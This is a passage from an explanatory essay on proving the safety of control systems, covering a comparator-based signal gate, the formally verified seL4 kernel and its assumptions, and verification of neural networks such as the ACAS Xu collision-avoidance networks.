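*Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, a Sandia report, warns against simple probabilities of this kind, calling an estimate of the chance of accidentally generating a unique signal "deceptive" because it depends on the other traffic on the channel. McGovney and Jensen have a better basis for assuming coin tosses, because the hash function scrambles any wrong password, however regular. But this helps only when the failure passes through the hash function.

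### Inside the comparator

Because the design assumes that the software has failed, the comparator has to work. For each bit, two parallel detectors check whether the processors agree, so if one breaks, the other can still catch a mismatch. The output signal must pass through two blocking gates in series, so a single broken gate can't let mismatched data through.

Duplicated parts can hide a fault, because the comparator may seem to work normally after one part of a pair has broken. A self-test therefore runs each time the power comes on, before the processors can start. It sends test signals to every detector and checks the output of every blocking gate. A correct test produces a particular number, which the software also checks in case the self-test is broken. As with an industrial trip, protection depends on how often the test runs, and equipment left on for a year would not be tested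 this way during that time.

When the comparator finds a mismatch, it clears all the outputs and sets an alarm that neither processor can cancel. Otherwise, two failed processors could keep writing random values until a pair matched. At a million attempts a second, this would take an average of about 0.07 seconds for 16-bit values and about 18 minutes for 30-bit values.

The alarm resembles a strong link's lockup after a wrong event, but a system reset clears the alarm. In an accident, a failing power supply might reset the system repeatedly. Spray and Cooper, who completed Mueller's draft of the Sandia report on the unique signal, considered a similar danger for the older type of strong link that crews could reset. They assumed that an electrical fault might operate it as fast as possible for 30 days. If a fault reset McGovney and Jensen's system once a second for that long and supplied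 a new wrong password each time, it would make about 2.6 million attempts. With a 20-bit register, at least one would probably match. With 30 bits, the chance of a match would be about one in 400, and engineers would need 42 bits to bring it below one in a million. They could easily provide 42 bits, but they would first have to know how many attempts could occur in an accident.

### Identical wrong answers

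The comparator accepts any value on which the two processors agree, even if that value is wrong, whereas a strong link's steel teeth accept only one pattern.

This leaves a gap in McGovney and Jensen's calculation, which assumes that a failed program will write either the covered values or the result of unscrambling them with a wrong password. Suppose the program instead jumps to the last instruction of the output routine, which writes whatever number the processor already holds. Both processors run the same software and may have been doing the same task, so they may hold the same number. If both held 1, which is very common in programs, the comparator would receive 0x0001 twice and turn on output 0.

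A longer sequence of unusual values would make this much less likely, but the remaining chance would depend on what else the program does, and nobody can calculate it by counting bits. Spray and Cooper explain that a system's design makes it tend toward certain responses in an accident, so engineers can't treat an unknown response as random.

The danger is greater after someone has used the system properly. The password and the recovered output may remain in memory, and the output is the same in both processors, so a later fault that wrote the leftover output would pass the comparator. McGovney and Jensen do not discuss erasing either one. Once a weapon buffer has held a unique signal, Cooper requires as much assurance that it has been erased as that a strong link has been reset. A gate that opens only once could avoid some of this problem, but a gate that people use every day could not.

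The comparator also departs from how weapon designers send a unique signal. In 1989 three Sandia directors wrote that each of the signal's 24 events needed its own message. Cooper explains why by imagining someone spelling "Albuquerque" over the telephone, one letter per call. A crossed line could easily deliver the whole word by accident in a single call, but with separate calls it would have to deliver the right letter 11 times in a row. McGovney and Jensen instead compare all the bits at once, because every extra bit gives another chance to catch a mismatch. This catches disagreements between the two processors, but if they agree by mistake, a single write can deliver the whole output.

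### Does a covered value count as storage?

Spray and Cooper identify equipment that breaks the rule against storing a unique signal by asking what would have to change if the signal changed. In McGovney and Jensen's design, engineers would have to replace both covered values, so the processors store some information about the output. But someone who cannot guess the password can learn nothing about the output from a covered value, because with a suitable hash it could hide any of the 65,536 possible values. The design therefore breaks the rule as written, but it largely achieves the rule's purpose.

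Others avoided storing a signal in readable form before the Sandia engineers did. Processors in weapon systems have used one-way transforms since the mid- to late 1970s, according to Cooper, in *Mathematical investigation of one-way transform matrix options*. A one-way transform converts the crew's signal to a number from which the signal should be very hard to recover. The system can compare this number with a stored one to confirm that the crew entered the right signal. Cooper looked for ways an accident might reverse the transforms and found no weakness.

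Spray and Cooper nevertheless called the method "non-ideal" because it is hard to be sure that no accident could reverse a transform. They also worried that the method could allow repeated attempts. McGovney and Jensen's hash differs from these transforms because it supplies information needed to produce the output, rather than only confirming that a signal was right.

### Fire, damage and valid requests

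McGovney and Jensen consider broken components, but they do not analyze what a fire or crash would do to the comparator. It is an active protection made of electronic gates, which need power and can fail when they overheat. In their example, the comparator's output is a rise in voltage on one wire, which a short circuit beyond the comparator could also produce.

Spray and Cooper advise against relying on circuits that detect and block accidental signals, because an accident may break the circuits. They are writing about the equipment where crews enter a unique signal, but a comparator has the same weakness. Engineers could have the comparator send a complex pattern to a mechanical strong link, since McGovney and Jensen say their method can produce complex waveforms. But the strong link and the barrier around it would then provide the protection in a fire.

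Someone able to replace the software in both processors could have them write 0x0001 directly, without the password. The gate also opens for anyone who enters the right password. Like a strong link, it has no way to determine whether the request is authorized or wise.

### What the software contributes

McGovney and Jensen conclude that their method requires "only an analyzable hardware design" and no knowledge of how often software fails. This is mostly right, because the protection comes from the comparator, the mathematics of the hash function and the absence of the password. The software is needed mainly to produce the output when the password arrives, which serves the "always" side of the always/never problem.

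But the safety claim still depends on two facts about the software: neither processor keeps the password or the plain output in memory, and no fault can lead both to write the same dangerous value from somewhere else. Engineers can inspect the stored data, which is much easier than estimating a failure rate of one in a million. Ruling out every path by which the program could write a leftover value is harder. It requires a proof about the code, and even that proof would assume that the processors execute the code correctly.

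## What a formally verified kernel proves

McGovney and Jensen's gate needs a proof that covers every path through its program. The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers at the Australian institute NICTA and UNSW Sydney finished verifying in July 2009. The kernel's history since then is good evidence of what a proof adds to software and what it fails to protect against.

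### What a microkernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where code can change any memory and control any device. One mistake in the kernel can undo every other protection in the computer. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser points out in *seL4* (2026) that this implies thousands of bugs, at the usual estimate of one to three per 1,000 lines.

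Designers of a microkernel move as much as they can, including device drivers and file systems, out of the kernel and into ordinary programs, each confined to its own memory. The seL4 microkernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, which run programs, pass messages between them and control access to memory and devices. A program can use a device only if it holds a capability, a token that the program cannot forge.

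A gate's designers could give one small program the only capability for the output that opens the gate. A much larger program on the same processor could then fail in any way without reaching that output, much as stray current cannot enter an intact exclusion region. This isolation depends on the kernel being correct. The small program needs its own proof, because the kernel's proof doesn't cover the programs that run on it.

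### Refinement in one byte

In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Their method is called refinement. A concrete program refines an abstract one if the abstract program could do everything the concrete one does.

To prove this, they choose a relation *R* between concrete states and the abstract states they represent. They then show that whenever a concrete state *s* represents an abstract state σ and the program moves from *s* to *s*′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that *s*′ represents. If the starting states also match, every run of the program, however long, follows the specification.

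The Therac-25's counter makes a small example. Suppose the abstract specification records only whether the turntable check is required, and each pass of the setup routine must leave it required. The concrete program has a byte *c* with a value from 0 to 255, and the relation *R* is:

check required ⇔ *c* ≠ 0

The original routine replaced *c* with (*c* + 1) mod 256. For any *c* from 0 to 254, the new value is nonzero, which means "required", as specified. For *c* = 255, the new value is zero, which means "not required". The proof fails only at this value, the one that led to a patient in Yakima being exposed to the full beam. AECL's correction sets *c* to a fixed number. If that number is 1, the result is never zero, whatever *c* was before, so one line of reasoning covers all 256 values without testing each one.

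The seL4 proof has three layers. In the abstract specification, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick any program that is ready to run, or none. The executable model narrows this choice by having the scheduler search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays. Klein and colleagues proved that the model refines the specification and that the C code refines the model, so the C code also refines the specification.

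Most of the work in the first of these two proofs went into invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every kernel operation. One invariant is that the links in a list of waiting programs always point to the right places. Every operation has to preserve this invariant, even operations unrelated to the list, because a stray pointer anywhere could damage the list. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants.

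The proof assumes almost nothing about the programs running on the kernel. It allows a program to make any change to the memory it can reach, so the result covers faulty and malicious programs without a list of possible attacks. This is the closest software has come to Donnell's idea of assured safety, although the proof covers unlisted inputs but not unlisted physical conditions.

### Effort and defects

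In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, in which programmers write the processor's instructions directly. The proof covered about 7,500 of the lines of C. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines largely by hand, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked them.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already found 16 defects in the C code. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates. In one, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero. Many of these small errors could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The earlier proof about the executable model had led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct errors in the design. The C code had seen only light use before the proof, so we can't tell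 from these numbers how many defects thorough testing would have found.

Changing the kernel can take a lot of work because a change may break the proof. Adding one simple system call took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. A new kind of single-use capability changed less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke many invariants. This extra work would matter less for a safety gate, whose program should rarely change.

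### Security properties and machine code

In their 2009 paper, Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's objection that such a proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but argue that the specification's errors are easier to find. The specification is a third of the size of the code in the same notation, and it uses simpler concepts. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* similarly warns that formal proofs establish what people have stated, which is not necessarily what they mean.

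The seL4 researchers later narrowed this gap by proving that the specification has properties people want. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes two of these properties, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authority.

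The researchers could prove integrity for the abstract specification alone, and refinement then guaranteed it for the C code. Confidentiality was harder because the original specification let the scheduler pick any program that was ready. A kernel could obey that rule and still reveal a secret bit by running program A first when the bit was 0 and program B first when it was 1. The researchers had to remove such choices from the specification before they could extend the result to the code. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the first confidentiality theorem also required the system to turn off direct memory access and deliver no interrupts from devices.

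Another proof dealt with the compiler, the program that translates C into the instructions a processor runs. The usual compiler for seL4 is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs. The researchers built a tool that proves, for this kernel, that the compiler's output matches the C code, so they didn't have to verify the compiler itself. They found no compiler errors, only small differences between their interpretation of C and the one built into the compiler.

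| Work | Effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code is correct, including new tools | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to earlier work | 3.4 |
| Proving that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

The kernel and its correctness proof together cost $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding grade of conventional security certification, which doesn't require a proof about the code. Their 2009 paper gave the $1,000 figure as $10,000, which they later said was a typo.

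### The proofs in 2026

Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the seL4 proofs had grown to well over a million lines. Later that year Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original work, announced two more results. In June it finished the correctness proof on RISC-V processors for a version of seL4 that can strictly limit each task's processor time. In August it finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, with funding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The proofs still cover only systems that use one processor core.

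Heiser also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This makes a whole operating system very hard to verify, but it is encouraging for a gate. If the rule holds for small programs, a gate with a specification a tenth the size of seL4's would need about a hundredth of the effort.

AI may change how much work such proofs take. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal, down to its machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language and proof checker. According to the researchers' account in a Punjabi-language news report by ETV Bharat (2026), the work took four weeks and would normally take expert teams years. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the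 code, and in both cases the agents proved that the copy was insecure.

Lean checks the 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, which is about three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. AI has reduced the work of producing the proof far more than the work of making sure that it proves the right thing.

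The checker can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in Lean's own proof checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of them, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. De Moura accepts that a compiler bug could still cause this checker to fail, so his colleague used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. De Moura thinks the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug. Like Brewer, he is judging that two things are independent, but his case is fairly strong because the second version also has a proof that links it to the first.

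The seL4 proofs use Isabelle, which keeps the code that people must trust very small and lets a separate program recheck its proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proofs to worry about their assumptions instead. What happened to seL4 in 2026 supports that advice.

### What the proofs assume

According to the foundation, which now maintains seL4, the main assumptions are:

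- The assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm processors, is correct.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and puts it in a correct initial state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address translation correctly.
- No device overwrites the kernel through direct memory access, which lets equipment such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor.

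The kernel can block a program from changing protected memory, but a device with direct memory access, such as a network card, can change that memory without going through the kernel. To prevent this, engineers can verify the software that controls the card, or use separate hardware that limits which memory the card can reach.

In July 2026 one of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) corrected a critical flaw that had affected every earlier version on some 32-bit Arm processors, including verified versions. A program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use, because the kernel did not check for this. The theorem that the kernel never crashes was still true, but it assumed correct cache management and so did not rule out this crash.

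Later in the year, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover in verified versions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues that the next release fixed. The explicit list of assumptions helped by identifying which code to audit.

Flaws in processors are harder to correct. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, exploits the way a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its cache, which another program can detect by timing its own access to memory. The confidentiality proof excludes timing leaks, so Spectre did not contradict it, but it showed how much the proof leaves uncovered. Software alone cannot always close such leaks. Sison (2026) describes tests in which x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing much of their internal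 state. He and his colleagues are adding requirements for protection against timing leaks to the seL4 proofs.

For a safety gate, a leak matters only if the gate depends on a secret, as McGovney and Jensen's does to some extent. Rowhammer is a more dangerous attack, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighboring rows change. A changed bit could give a program a capability it should not have, even if the kernel's code has no mistakes. Heiser writes that the proof's guarantees no longer hold if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

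### Attacks and tests by outsiders

In its HACMS program, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired a team to attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. The attackers began with full control of one part of the mission computer but could not break into the rest. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA invited the public to try to steal a drone protected by seL4. According to Heiser, nobody compromised the system.

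These trials are good evidence that the separation works in a real machine, especially since the helicopter team started from inside. But the attackers had limited time, and their failure is little evidence that an untried attack would also fail. Every kernel version released before July 2026, including those that existed during the trials, had the cache flaw, although it affected only some processors and most programs would not have had the capabilities to trigger it.

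Compilers allow a more systematic comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the C program requires. Researchers at the University of Utah wrote a tool that generates random C programs to find compilers that translate them incorrectly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, they spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding a wrong translation in the version then under development. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. The errors they had found in earlier versions of CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

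Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found much the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined three verified systems in which several computers work together and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

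These studies and seL4's own record suggest that proofs work very well for the code they cover, and that the remaining errors occur mostly where that code meets hardware or unverified software. A gate built from verified software should therefore have few devices, no direct memory access and little unverified code.

### Sandia's proofs for damaged circuits

A weapon's controls must also be safe when the hardware is damaged. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues describe work at Sandia on this problem in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*. They want to prove that the digital controls in nuclear weapons meet "always/never" requirements. They consider this feasible because, although the requirements are unusually strict, the devices are often simpler than commercial ones.

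The engineers start with a simple model of the device, in which the safety requirements are easy to identify. They add detail in steps until the model is close to something they can build in silicon, and prove at each step that it still meets the requirements. This method is called refinement. seL4 also uses it, but here the engineers build the design and the proof together.

To cover abnormal conditions, they simulate how a physical event such as a burst of radiation affects the circuit's voltages, and work out which digital values it changes. They then add those changes to the formal model as events that can happen at any time.

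Suppose a controller stores "locked" as 000 and "open" as 111, and treats every other pattern as locked. A proof can show that the controller never reaches 111 if radiation can flip at most two bits before the controller restores the pattern to 000. The proof fails if radiation can flip all three, so the engineers have to find out whether a single burst can do that.

Sandia's method directly addresses one of the weakest assumptions in the seL4 proofs, that the hardware works correctly. It covers combinations of upsets that nobody has thought of, provided that each upset is of a kind already in the model. Engineers therefore have to know how damage will change the circuit. Radiation that flips bits is easy to represent in a model made of bits, but a fire may melt the connections between components, and the circuit may then no longer behave like a digital device.

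### A model and a machine

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave, because a proof concerns mathematical objects and a processor is not one. The seL4 Foundation agrees that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, which people have to check by other means. For example, a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory can make the kernel break its specification.

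The foundation replies that a short, explicit list of assumptions is far easier to check than thousands of lines of code. The objection also applies to every other engineering argument, including the argument for a strong link, which fails if a part contains the wrong alloy. Engineers address that risk by inspecting the parts rather than rejecting the argument.

This reply is convincing in normal environments. There, a proof also helps with the programming mistakes for which IEC 61508 gives no failure rate. If the proof rules those mistakes out, the remaining risk comes from errors in the specification, false assumptions and random hardware failures, and engineers can at least measure hardware failures.

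The reply is much weaker in an abnormal environment. A strong link's safety claim relies on melting points, which still hold in a fire. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor stays within its operating conditions, which it does not do in a fire. A verified program could reliably keep a gate shut until the processor fails, but after that a physical barrier would have to keep it shut.

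## What can be proved about a neural network

People proved seL4 correct by writing out, in a form a proof checker could verify, why each piece of its code does what the specification requires. Nobody can explain each of a neural network's learned numbers this way. But the numbers stay fixed after training, so the network is an ordinary, though very long, formula. A program can analyze that formula and prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a range, including untested ones.

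### A proof by hand

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each of its inputs by a learned number, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a very small network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose *y* must always stay between 0 and 1. The quickest way to check this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single values. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ does too. The total inside *h*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 1. These ranges only guarantee that *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

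These interval bounds are true but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as if they could vary independently. For *y* to reach −1, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ would have to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second at the same time.

A tighter proof considers separately the cases where the second unit is off and on:

- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at most 1, then *h*₂ = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which lies between 0 and 1.
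- If *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 1, then *h*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, and subtracting it from *x*₁ + *x*₂ leaves *y* = 1.

Every input falls under one of these cases, so *y* always stays between 0 and 1.

The first unit needed no split because its total is never negative. Each undecided unit can be on or off, so *k* of them give up to 2ᵏ cases, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Many of these cases are impossible, and settling one unit often settles others. But *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

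Better bounds can reduce the need for splitting. Write *s* for *x*₁ + *x*₂, so that *h*₁ = *s*. Over the allowed range, *h*₂ is at most *s*/2 and at least *s* − 1. So *y* is at least *s* − *s*/2 = *s*/2, which is never negative, and at most *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1. This proves the requirement without splitting into cases, but it depends on choosing the right lines as bounds. Using 0 instead of *s* − 1 as the lower bound on *h*₂ is also valid, but gives only *y* ≤ 2. Modern tools search for good lines automatically and split cases where the bounds are still too loose.

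### Aircraft that must not collide

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might not fit in certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

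Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It then scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties as inequalities and searched for any input that would violate them. Two of the properties require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested, and the proofs took about eight hours for one property and three and a half for the other.

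Other properties were harder to prove. One is a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs used 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

For another property, the tool found an input on which a network contradicted the original table. Simulations had already suggested such a disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A failed proof of this kind is useful because it provides an example of the error.

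The same problems are now easy. In a 2026 competition, three tools each solved all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since these tools ran on graphics processors.

### The verification competitions

Researchers have held a competition for neural network verification tools every year since 2020. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines the straight-line bounds described above with case splitting, won both times.

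The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million learned numbers, which was also in the 2025 competition. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property is that the network's answer will not change if the image is altered within certain limits. Some properties cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to all 150,528 input values.

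A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. One set of problems used networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every problem. Another set used two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, have internal operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The overall winner proved only 123 of the 200 properties in this set, even though the transformers had already been made shallower and narrower and one of their usual components had been replaced.

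A tool called ACT reported all 200 properties in the set as proved. That may be a real advance, but very few of the properties are known to be false, so the set would rarely reveal that a tool was reporting false properties as proved. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

On the hardest image problems, making a classifier easier to verify reduces its accuracy. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify, then tried to prove 10,000 properties of each. About 5 percent of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. One classifier, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of each color value's range, was right on 84 percent of ordinary test images, and the tool could prove that it would stay right on 66 percent under such changes. For another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the range, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. Kaulen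 chose 60 of the properties for the competition, including many of the hardest, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

No tool proved any of the 45 properties tested on a set of traffic sign recognizers. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36, so most of the properties were false. The other nine are unsettled.

The results most relevant to safety come from much smaller networks. One set of 12 problems tests whether a control system that starts in a safe state will stay in one, for every state in a bounded region rather than only those near a test example. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 learned numbers and two to six inputs. The proofs also depend on a model of how the controlled machine moves, which engineers have to check separately, as they do a weak link's melting point.

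These methods can prove useful properties of small controllers and narrow properties of some much larger networks. The proofs cover inputs nobody listed, as a strong link's safety argument covers unlisted accidents. But a reviewer can follow the argument about melting points in a few minutes, and has to trust the tool for a proof with 1.5 million cases because nobody can follow that many.

### Wrong answers and rounding errors

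The tools sometimes give wrong results. In the 2026 competition, the organizers recorded 94 incorrect results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. These counts include cases where a tool claimed to have found a counterexample but didn't supply it. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Its developers built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. A clean record is encouraging, but it shows only that nobody produced a valid counterexample to anything the tool claimed to have proved.

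The seL4 proofs are safer in this respect because a small, separate program can recheck them. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar long-term goal for the competition, which is to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs. Many proofs use exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each step. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. The same numbers in a different order, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, give 1. A network adds long lists of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders.

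In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error to systematically find inputs that violate what a verification tool claimed to have proved. They first adjusted the brightness of a test image, so the violations did not break the guarantee for the original image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations within the guaranteed distance of unaltered test images. *TAO* (2025) still describes the failure of networks with proofs in exact arithmetic when they run on real hardware as a practical problem.

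Engineers can avoid the problem by making each calculated range slightly wider than exact arithmetic would require, so that it always contains the true value despite rounding. At least one tool in the competition, PyRAT, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. A tool can also use exact arithmetic, but Katz and colleagues found this at least ten times slower. They used rounded arithmetic with regular checks for accumulated error, and acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

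The competition's organizers have not fully solved the problem either. They run each claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software and tolerate an error of up to 0.0001 in its outputs. A counterexample that needs this tolerance earns points but does not count against a tool that reported a proof. The organizers accept that the answer for inputs extremely close to a boundary may depend on how the computer does the arithmetic.

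If a proof shows that an output stays well below a dangerous value, rounding is unlikely to push it that high, and engineers can calculate how large the margin has to be. The attacks that exploit rounding work on inputs where the margin is almost zero.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a classifier of any size without analyzing its internal structure. It copies the input many times, adds random noise to each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and accepts the most common answer. If almost all the noisy copies give the same answer, a small change to the original input cannot change which answer is most common.

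Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how large the change can be. Suppose the noise on each input value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B the probability of the next most common one. The vote cannot change within a distance

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

of the original input. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, and the certified radius is

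*R* = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

The formula works because moving the center of the noise can change an answer's probability only by a limited amount. A move of 1.16 is 2.326 times the standard deviation of 0.5. In the worst case, that is just enough to lower the leading answer's probability from 99 to 50 percent and raise its rival's from 1 to 50 percent.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large radius can still mean a tiny change to each value. VGGNet16's images have 150,528 color values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of only 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store color. If only one value changes, the same radius lets it move across its entire range.

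The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by sampling, so the guarantee is statistical. If about 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, the calculation used for testing software gives 95 percent confidence that *p*_A is at least 0.99, and therefore the same confidence in the radius of 1.16. The samples could still, by chance, have missed a second answer that occurs more than 1 percent of the time.

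Ten thousand times as much sampling only roughly doubles the guaranteed radius. Three million copies in agreement would support a *p*_A of 0.999999, but the radius would rise only to about 2.38.

This guarantee is structured like the claim for a weak link, with a mathematical law and a measured premise. Engineers measure a material's melting point once, but they have to measure *p*_A again for every input. The classifier also has to keep voting on noisy copies of each input when it is in use, because the theorem applies to the result of the vote, not to the original network.

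### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

The tools in the competitions don't require an explanation of why a network works. Some researchers have tried to make proofs shorter by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what calculation a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, studies very small transformers that learned to pick the largest number from a list.

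Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, which makes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The most direct proof is to run the network on all of them. But suppose researchers find that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. They could check how much more attention one number gets than another for each of the 4,096 pairs, and separately check that the network copies correctly. From these results they could derive a minimum accuracy for all 16.8 million lists.

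The proof is valid even if the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A program uses the explanation to choose which quantities to calculate, and errors or gaps in it lower the guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a high guaranteed accuracy. This use is sensible, but much more modest than certifying a system for dangerous work.

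Gross and colleagues found that more understanding of a network made the proofs shorter, but they could not shorten the part about copying by much. They studied only one-layer networks that lacked several standard components of a language model, and left larger models and more complex tasks to future work.

The main obstacle to scaling is a problem called compounding structureless errors. An explanation describes most of what a network does, but small differences remain between the explanation and the network's behavior, with no apparent pattern. Suppose there are 100 differences, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a deep network, these allowances build up from layer to layer until the proof guarantees almost nothing.

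Gross and colleagues suggest analyzing what typically happens instead of the worst case. That might scale better, but the result would no longer be a proof. Even a proven minimum accuracy is an average, so a network with a proven accuracy of 99 percent on 16.8 million lists could still be wrong on 168,000 of them, and the proof would not identify which ones. That would be unacceptable for a safety gate if any of the errors opened it.

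### The specification gap

A proof about a network needs a specification written in terms of its inputs and outputs. Researchers could write one for the ACAS Xu networks because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. "The other aircraft is close and directly ahead" becomes a few inequalities, and "do not advise clear of conflict" becomes a comparison of scores.

Even then, one of the ten properties was specified wrongly. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score if the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The tool correctly found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the researchers later decided that this behavior was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

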